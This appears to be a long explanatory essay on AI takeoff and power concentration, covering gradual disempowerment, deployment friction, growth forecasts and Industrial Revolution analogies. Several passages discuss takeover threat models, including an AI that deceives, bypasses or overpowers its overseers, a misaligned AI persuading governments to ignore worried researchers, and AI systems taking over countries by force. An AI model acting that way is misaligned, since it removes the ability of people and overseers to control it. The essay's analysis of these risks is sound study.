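Public opposition to data centres has had a more direct effect on AI companies. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state. Each new site needs land, electricity and often water, which local officials can sometimes refuse. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large planned data centre after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer kept pursuing the project outside the city limits. Local votes like this can delay or move construction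 but are unlikely to stop a national build-out.

None of these changes has yet made a decisive act much easier or harder. AI companies still need the consent of people who may never use their products, and officials can still overrule the AI systems that advise them. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns what happens if that changes.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no person or AI ever seizes power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people. A state that lets its population starve or flee loses its workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do,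 and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people would remove a state's dependence on its citizens. The state could then raise most of its revenue by taxing AI companies. It would resemble today's rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and have less need to listen to their citizens. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little to withhold if the government ignored the result.

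Replacing people with AI would be hard to resist because it rewards those who do it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster competitors, and a state that refuses to automate falls behind its rivals. Trying to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost their job to AI, those people depend on a government that needs them less than it did when they paid taxes.

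People might not notice their share of influence shrinking at first, because they would also be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment might follow, with AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

There is little evidence that this has begun. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the share of American output paid to workers has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They forecast the effects of AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and their argument depends on progress continuing that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these accounts have in common.

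The strongest objection is that even if most people lost their influence, some would keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the companies, chips and land even if human labour became worthless, so the income from AI would go to the owners. A fairly small number of people would also run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems did what they wanted, these leaders could ask for honest advice and learn that they were about to lose control. They would then have a strong reason to make a deal to prevent it, and they would be few enough to manage it. The likely result would be extreme power in the hands of a few people. The essay's guess is that a future in which all humans lose power, even though researchers have solved technical alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned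 AI.

Kulveit replied in a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that formal power need not remain real power. In the thirteenth century, the English king had a large say in what taxes were collected and could spend the money. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say over them. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, not the person who leads it. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and the rest of the state and its citizens would fight that.

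Another of the paper's co-authors doubted that leaders would cooperate. Some might agree to let their AI act without constraint after a hundred years if they could be rich and powerful until then. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, who need power in the short term to have any later. Even if all leaders want to cooperate, they may not agree on how to divide the gains.

Another commenter thought the example of the English kings supported the opposite conclusion, because they did not lose their power slowly and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. By this analogy, AI systems would take over a few countries by force and the others would then give way, which is much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

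The objection seems right about the order of events, because people who control neither AI nor much property would lose their influence long before presidents and chief executives do. Kulveit's reply gives some reason to doubt that those leaders would be safe afterwards, but it is less clear why they would fail to act on honest warnings.

If a few leaders come to hold power through obedient AI, fewer people can refuse their orders, and a decisive act becomes easier. If the leaders lose real control as well, such an act may still be technically possible, but no human could order it. A government that foresaw this would have to act while its officials could still do without the AI systems they were supposed to restrain. Because dependence grows a little with each task they hand over, it would be hard to tell when that time was running out.

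## What could keep AI from changing the world before superintelligence?

A new AI ability changes the economy or the balance of power only when people put it to use, and that can take years. Deployment friction is anything that delays the use of an existing ability. It could undermine Christiano's argument, because his second premise is that people will deploy weaker AI before stronger AI arrives. If the delays are long enough, the first superintelligence could appear in a world much like today's.

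### Where the delays come from

Unreliability is one source of delay, because people have to check the work of an AI that makes unpredictable mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot catch its own errors. It will complete 82% of 20-step tasks correctly, but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

An average score can hide this problem. Two agents might each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. If one fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest. If the other fails at random, a person has to check every invoice. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and several colleagues propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

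Liability gives people a reason to keep checking even when the AI is usually right. A patient can sue a doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, but few patients would sue a doctor for not asking one. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, including for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

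Regulation can leave a slow stage in a process that AI has otherwise sped up. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that finds drugs instantly cuts the total from twelve years to eight, and making the AI smarter would not shorten it further. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that clinical trials are such a bottleneck but do not treat it as permanent. They ask, for example, what stops researchers from doing more of the testing by computer simulation. But some institutions resist change for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

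Even when no rules restrict it, a new tool saves little if the work around it stays the same. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for colleagues to review it or for customers to decide what they want. In competitive fields, the savings can disappear altogether. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many motions, the case may cost as much as before and end the same way.

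Other delays are physical. An AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it over thousands of charging cycles and build a factory to make it. Capable robots would help with the factory, and they may not be far off. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

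Finally, a company may keep its best models to itself because it thinks they are unsafe to release, wants to hide them from rivals, or has more profitable uses for the chips. This delays everyone except the company. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views of whether a company could get far this way. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project and others, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress needs constant feedback from real use, in which case a secretive company would fall behind. But an AI company can get a good deal of feedback without releasing its models by using them for its own programming and research.

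### How factories adopted electricity

The economic historian Paul David published the best-known study of such a delay in 1990. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach about half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade, some forty years after the first stations opened.

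The old factories explain most of this delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the shaft. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the existing shafts. This saved some fuel, but everyone went on working as before.

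The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

Steam was slow to pay off. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy (cited in IMF 2025).

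These cases don't establish a standard delay of forty years. Krugman considers electrification a good example but would give equal weight to two others: the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which came without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. AI also has an advantage over the electric motor. It runs on computers that offices already own, so nobody has to wait for a building to wear out before trying it, though they still have to redesign the work, which is slower.

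### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor base a general forecast on this kind of history. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. By "normal," they mean that AI will affect society through the same stages as earlier technologies, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages in how AI transforms the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later ones depend on people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades, even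 if invention is fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast allows for AI to keep improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the pair's essay. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange and said that if a breakthrough came the next day, it should not make anyone more sceptical of the essay either.

They also warn against mistaking access for use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, gives a similar contrast for the United States, where 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all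 working hours. These figures are now old and use has grown since, but they still show how much user counts can overstate the change in how people work.

The forecast is less certain about AI that improves itself. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI itself and a better design would not remove them. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stated this condition up front, writing that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

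Christiano expects that no single actor will get a moment for decisive action because its rivals will be too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They expect that even a company with an extraordinary AI would still need customers, suppliers and the consent of regulators, so the AI alone would not give it the power to act decisively.

### Yudkowsky's unchanged economy

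Yudkowsky used the same frictions to reach an almost opposite conclusion in his 2021 response to Christiano. He wrote that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Perfect machine translation would not open up world trade, because many trade barriers have nothing to do with language. Governments could already allow more immigration and house building if they badly wanted to double their economies, and he expected them to be no more willing to allow houses built by AI.

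Because of these frictions, he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI appeared that could act without anyone's permission. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of commercial products, so the public would not be used to the most dangerous system.

Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that better AI does not quickly make the economy bigger while people and institutions decide how it gets used. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can keep control of even very capable AI, but Yudkowsky thinks this control lasts only until an AI can deceive, bypass or overpower the people who exercise it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts part of each view, granting that diffusion is slow but disputing that AI is merely a tool.

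Much depends on which frictions would still hold against an AI, or a person using one, that ignored the rules.

| Source of delay | Effect on an actor that ignores the rules |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability | Large, since a failed attempt would warn everyone else |
| Liability | Almost none, if the actor expects to win |
| Regulation | Small, unless a government notices and acts in time |
| Reorganising work | Moderate, since the actor has to change only its own organisation |
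| Physical equipment | Large, unless the act needs only software |
| Models kept internal | Helpful to the actor, since others cannot prepare |

Laws and habits would thus delay everyone else's defences more than they would delay a decisive act. In Yudkowsky's version, the leader faces the unchanged world that the single-project picture requires, and a plan made today might still fit it. But laws and habits delay the use of AI more than its development, so a rival laboratory might also have an unreleased model that is almost as good. To get a moment for decisive action, the leader therefore needs a large lead over other laboratories as well as an unchanged economy.

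Christiano anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that current AI is slow to deploy, but expected powerful AI to be deployed quickly and the systems in between at an intermediate speed. This is plausible because a capable AI can do much of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. In a later discussion, one of Christiano's defenders argued that bad regulation survives when growth is 2% or 3% a year but would not survive growth of 20% or 30%. Once one country allowed the new technology, others would see themselves falling behind and allow it too.

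Competition of this kind takes time to work. The Covid-19 pandemic tested how fast institutions can move when they have a strong reason to. Yudkowsky thought they did badly, complaining that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. Yet regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, when a new vaccine normally takes many years. Governments could probably remove many obstacles if several years separate economically powerful AI from superintelligence, but most of today's obstacles would remain if the gap is only a few months.

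### A thousandfold disagreement about growth

Economic forecasts differ enormously because people disagree about friction. In an interview with AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that some thoughtful people who have studied the question expect advanced AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth at its peak, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000% a year or more.

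An economy growing at 2% a year is 64% larger after 25 years, and an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth makes it 77% larger. An economy growing at 1,000% a year becomes eleven times as large in one year and doubles every three and a half months, much faster than the one-year doubling in Christiano's growth test.

Cotra traces the disagreement to two readings of history. People who expect little change look at the past 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year throughout and the arrival of electricity, radio, television and computers didn't visibly raise the rate. They think new technology is what keeps growth at 2%, and that AI will be the next technology to do so. They also argue that everything turns out to be harder than it looks in advance.

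People who expect explosive growth point out that growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. It was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so today's 2% is already very fast by historical standards. They explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI and robots that could do everything needed to make more AI and robots would create a similar loop. It could run much faster, because factories can make machines faster than families can raise children.

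Neither side is much persuaded by the other's case, because each has an explanation for the other's mistake. The first group thinks people always expect a revolution and overlook the bottlenecks. The second thinks its critics assume there will be bottlenecks without checking how much each would slow things down. A bottleneck might keep growth well below 1,000% and still leave it far above 2%. Cotra, who leans towards faster growth, would like more direct measurement of whether AI speeds up software development and AI research. An early randomised trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools made programmers slower, though she did not expect this to remain true.

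Some of the disagreement is also about what people mean by an AI that can do everything humans can. Cotra recalls a panel in New York where seven or eight of about ten speakers thought such an AI would probably exist by 2030. Eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked how the two views fit together, some speakers fell back on a much weaker definition of such an AI.

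The last 150 years are good evidence about technologies that help people work, but weaker evidence about machines that replace people completely, because nobody has yet built such machines. The forecast of explosive growth also depends on nearly complete replacement, in mines and factories as well as offices. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and AI makes the rest instantaneous, output per worker can rise only about tenfold until somebody automates the last tenth. So both readings could be right about different periods, if frictions keep growth ordinary for years and the feedback loop starts only when AI and robots can do nearly everything.

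### What the record of 2026 shows

In November 2026, AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics while the American job market looked fairly ordinary. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). That month, hiring stalled and unemployment was 4.0% (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, HRD America, December 2026).

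The proof faced almost none of the obstacles that slow AI down elsewhere. A computer could check every step, so nobody had to trust Claude to be right. Alpöge didn't need a regulator's approval or a new factory, and a mistake would not have injured anyone. We can therefore learn a lot from the proof about what AI can do, but little about how soon it will change the way a hospital or a tax office works.

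Job losses from AI have been small so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count is only a rough guide, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised because AI was doing the work.

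Models also do worse at ordinary professional work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

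This matches what Kapoor and colleagues call a growing chasm between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Both tests used models that may soon be out of date, and 82% is a good score on professional work. But an employer who has to find and fix the other 18% may save less time than the score suggests.

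Adoption is much faster in some fields than in others, as the sudden rise of AI use in mathematics preprints suggests. Narayanan told an audience of machine-learning researchers in July that their community was having to adapt first because AI was advancing so fast in software engineering and AI research. This unevenness favours Yudkowsky's picture, because friction seems to be lowest in the work that produces better AI and higher in much of the work that would prepare everyone else for it.

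Otherwise, the economic figures do little to decide between him and Narayanan and Kapoor, since both sides expected growth to stay ordinary at this stage. The figures don't refute Christiano either, because his four-year doubling could still begin later. They do count against believing both that superintelligence is only a year or two away and that weaker AI will transform the economy first. Forecasters disagree about how close superintelligence is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In Patel's account of their debate, Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

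### Why output may be the wrong thing to watch

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic output is a poor gauge of takeoff. In his view, what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New AI abilities would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but the abilities and the delays might differ, so anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

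He gave several reasons why power might shift first. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but an AI that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth it to a political faction that wants to take over a government. New products need testing and new factories, which can take longer than a war. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never adds to the output of ordinary businesses. And at first, an AI with bad aims might only have to persuade governments to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers, which is much easier than transforming the world economy.

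Kokotajlo also cited the European empires, which directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, although growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A critic replied that growth in the conquering countries had already risen. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and said that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

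The exchange weakens his historical example more than his main argument. A leader could gain decisive power while growth figures still look normal, so an ordinary economy in 2026 is only weak evidence that nobody is close to doing so. Kokotajlo considered the share prices of AI companies a significantly better gauge than world output, though still not a great one. Nvidia's revenue has also risen sharply, a change mostly hidden in total output. Neither measure would reveal much about a company that kept its most capable model secret, because investors and customers can respond only to what they know.

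## What does the Industrial Revolution show about a transition with no decisive actor?

The Industrial Revolution is the usual historical model for a gradual takeoff. The shift from hand production to machines and factories began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread across thousands of firms and several countries. It was the largest economic change in modern history, and no one planned or controlled it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, recalls hearing Christiano say that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo says that people who cite Christiano for this comparison also expect coalitions to form against any leader who gets too far ahead.

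Britain did lead for about a century without coming to rule the other industrial countries. Countries that had not industrialised fared much worse.

### How fast Britain grew

Growth was slow by the standards of the takeoff debate. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that output per head grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. The first rate doubles output per head in about 350 years, and the second in about 145.

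Growth accelerated over the period these averages cover. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated industrial output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. His figures for Britain are 10 in 1750, 16 in 1800, 25 in 1830 and 64 in 1860, which works out at annual growth of 0.9%, then 1.5%, then 3.2%. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, a textbook that reprints the figures, describes them as far from perfect. By comparison, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require the whole world economy to grow by about 19% a year for four years.

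Steam power took several decades to matter. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Yet John Kanefsky estimates that steam still provided only about a fifth of Britain's mechanical power in 1800, while waterwheels provided most of the rest. Steam's share was about half in 1830 and nine-tenths in 1870. This fits Crafts's finding that the economic gains from steam came only after 1830.

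Bairoch also estimated how much of the world's manufacturing each country did. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
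| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The figures include handmade goods, which is why China and South Asia come first in 1750. Britain's lead in modern industry alone was much larger. In 1860 it had 2% of the world's people and 40% to 45% of its modern industrial capacity. But the United States had overtaken Britain in total manufacturing by 1900, and Germany overtook it before the First World War.

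Even at its peak, Britain had no realistic way to stop other countries from industrialising. It would have had to close factories in France, Belgium, Germany and the United States and keep them closed, with an army much smaller than those of the large European powers.

### How Britain's lead leaked

British governments tried to stop the technology from leaving the country. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery between 1695 and 1799. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker to emigrate, and acts of 1774 and 1781 restricted exports of textile equipment. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to leave risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

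Foreigners offered good money to people who broke these laws. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, who had built a textile machine there. Samuel Slater read about the award in a newspaper and decided to leave Derbyshire for America, where he helped set up a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops and enticed workers away by offering high wages. Some of these workers later returned to England to get the latest machines and recruit more artisans.

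Officials caught few of the smugglers. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. Abroad, the government relied on a few officials such as its consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) finds that the restrictions became more contradictory and less enforceable over time. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the remaining controls on exporting machinery in 1843.

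The restrictions may still have delayed Britain's competitors, because a machine was of little use without someone who understood it. A spinning mule, one of the most advanced textile machines of the period, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. According to an American Economic Association article (2017) on the economist Réka Juhász's research, Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating while France was struggling to catch up. About a thousand British artisans moved to France during the eighteenth century, whereas thousands went to the Continent in the decades after 1815. The wars with France had also made crossing the Channel difficult, so the laws were probably only partly responsible for the delay.

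By the 1820s even experts disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought a copyist needed a full-size machine rather than a model. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, a pioneer of precision tools, overestimated what people without such tools could do.

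Once the technology reached the Continent, it kept spreading. William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. In 1817 his son John opened a works in Liège that made steam engines and later locomotives, and employed more than 2,000 people by the late 1830s. Some of the British workers who joined him went on to found their own companies elsewhere in Europe. Governments also helped. Macmillan describes how France put high taxes on British goods after 1815, and many German states formed a customs union in 1834 with a single tariff against outsiders.

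British firms also earned money by helping other countries catch up. In the early 1840s a British contractor and a British engineer took thousands of British workers to France to build the railway from Paris to Rouen. This may have weakened Britain's lead, but the people who did the work had no reason to turn it down.

Britain's rivals still took a long time to catch up in industry. On Bairoch's scale, Germany reached Britain's 1830 level of industrial output per head only in 1880. The United States had passed Britain by 1913, with a score of 126 against 115. So for much of the century these rivals were decades behind, much further than rivals are assumed to be in the argument for gradual takeoff. But a country that is behind in most things can stay safe by concentrating on the few that matter in a war, and Britain's rivals were closer in weapons. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad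 warship in 1859, a year before Britain launched its own.

### The First Opium War

China was behind in those things too. In 1839 Chinese officials seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium near Canton, trying to end a trade that British merchants supplied from India. Britain sent a fleet the following year.

Most of the British warships were wooden sailing ships of a kind much older than the factories. The newer technology mattered most on the rivers. Steamships could tow the sailing ships against the wind and current, and the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship built near Liverpool, could enter channels too shallow for large warships and attack forts and junks there. In 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. The canal carried grain to Beijing. The fleet then threatened Nanjing, and in August the Chinese government signed a treaty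 that gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and promised 21 million silver dollars.

China had about 400 million people, about fifteen times as many as the United Kingdom. It probably also still manufactured more in total, since Bairoch estimates that the two countries were roughly level only in 1860. Comparing their total output in 1839 would have given little warning of how the war would go. Steam was only one reason for the result. Chinese commanders also sent the emperor false reports of success, so he was slow to understand how badly the war was going.

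Two of Britain's rivals, the United States and France, obtained similar treaties in 1844 rather than defending China. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how the industrial powers used such treaties to keep tariffs low in both China and Japan, neither of which could set its own until the twentieth century. This denied them one of the tools that France and the German states had used to protect new industries from British competition.

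Between 1750 and 1913, industrial output per head on Bairoch's scale fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India. Cheap factory-made cloth was one cause, but China also had a catastrophic civil war, and India was under British rule. Forced low tariffs did not make decline inevitable. Japan also had them, but its government set up cotton mills and shipyards, equipped them with the latest British machinery and subsidised shipping lines to carry the country's exports.

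A balance of power among the leaders protected the leaders more than anyone else. Britain lacked a decisive strategic advantage over the world, but by 1842 it could dictate terms to China, the world's most populous country. If several AI companies or states keep each other in check, a country without advanced AI could be in a position like China's. The balance might even make things worse for that country if each leader fears losing territory or trade to the others.

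### Could anyone in 1780 have steered it?

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make industrialisation go well, with a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. His answer was that "it's really not clear you could have done all that much".

Garfinkel argues that an important event may offer little leverage. To have leverage, someone must find an outcome that could go either way, know which way is better, and expect the result to last. He thinks few decisions in history meet this standard. The founding choices of some major religions have lasted thousands of years, but he struggles to name many others that have lasted even hundreds. He still favoured work on AI risk, because he knew of no cause that offered much assurance of improving the distant future, and very few people were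 working on this one.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which people can delay but not divert. Much of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. They also cite Britain's failure to keep its machinery at home. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in people believing that automation is inevitable.

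Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. If Watt had died young, somebody else would probably have built a better steam engine within a few decades. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about who would own the engines, how long children would work beside them or which countries would be allowed to protect their own factories. A reply published by the Cosmos Institute argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again, and uses renewable energy as its model for AI.

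Several choices did shape industrialisation, most clearly those about working conditions. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and appointed inspectors to enforce these rules. Earlier acts had lacked effective enforcement. The mills kept growing under the new law, and other countries later passed similar laws.

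Patents affected which inventions people worked on. In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and some economists think this held back improvements by other engineers. The economic historian Petra Moser studied exhibits at nineteenth-century world's fairs and found that inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on fields such as scientific instruments, where they could protect an invention by keeping it secret.

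Governments also influenced where industry grew, sometimes by accident. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) used the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. The fighting disrupted trade with Britain much more in some parts of the French Empire than in others, for reasons unrelated to local industry. Regions that were better protected from British competition between 1803 and 1815 built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity. They kept more of it in the long run, and their industry produced more per head until the second half of the nineteenth century. The wars thus shaped local industry for decades before most of the benefit disappeared, which is roughly what Garfinkel would expect.

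The campaign against slavery is a better counterexample to his view. A small group in London founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. An Englishman in 1780 could have foreseen that the ban would be good, and it has lasted. But the campaign did little to steer industrialisation, since British mills kept buying cotton grown by enslaved people in the United States.

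Steering was also easier once people could see what was happening. Hardly anyone in 1780 knew that an industrial revolution had begun. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the US Treasury Secretary, sent Congress a report on how to encourage manufacturing. Juhász and Steinwender say that by 1800 observers could clearly see fundamental changes in the British economy. But they regard it as an open question how much of nineteenth-century industrialisation was due to government policy.

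People who worry about AI have the advantage of arguing about it in advance. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that governments now have policy tools that early nineteenth-century governments lacked, although they mostly leave the direction of AI to companies. But even the successful choices of the nineteenth century took many people and usually several attempts, so they look much more like Critch's pivotal processes than like a single pivotal act.

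### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The most obvious difference between the Industrial Revolution and a gradual AI takeoff is speed. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1833 62 years later. Parliament would have had about six years to respond if everything had happened ten times as fast, and about seven months at a hundred times the speed, which is hardly enough to hold an inquiry and pass a law.

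*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the years from 1925 to 2025 are compressed into a decade. If people's thinking did not speed up, it would be as though they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

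Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, notes that technologies with many uses, such as steam, have typically transformed societies very gradually and unevenly. He thinks AI could bring a period of unusually profound change, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming, if it ends up replacing human labour in most fields. The history is therefore a better guide to how large the change might be than to how much time people will have.

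Copying is also easier now. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history of how industrial techniques moved between countries, explains that spies often did not understand what they saw, and that skilled workers who moved abroad struggled with unfamiliar raw materials and tools. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets a copy that runs as well as the original on suitable chips. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers without stealing the weights, whereas nobody could reconstruct a power loom from the cloth it made. But having the weights does not give a rival the knowledge to build the next model, so what researchers know still matters, much as it did when the spinning mule arrived in Philadelphia.

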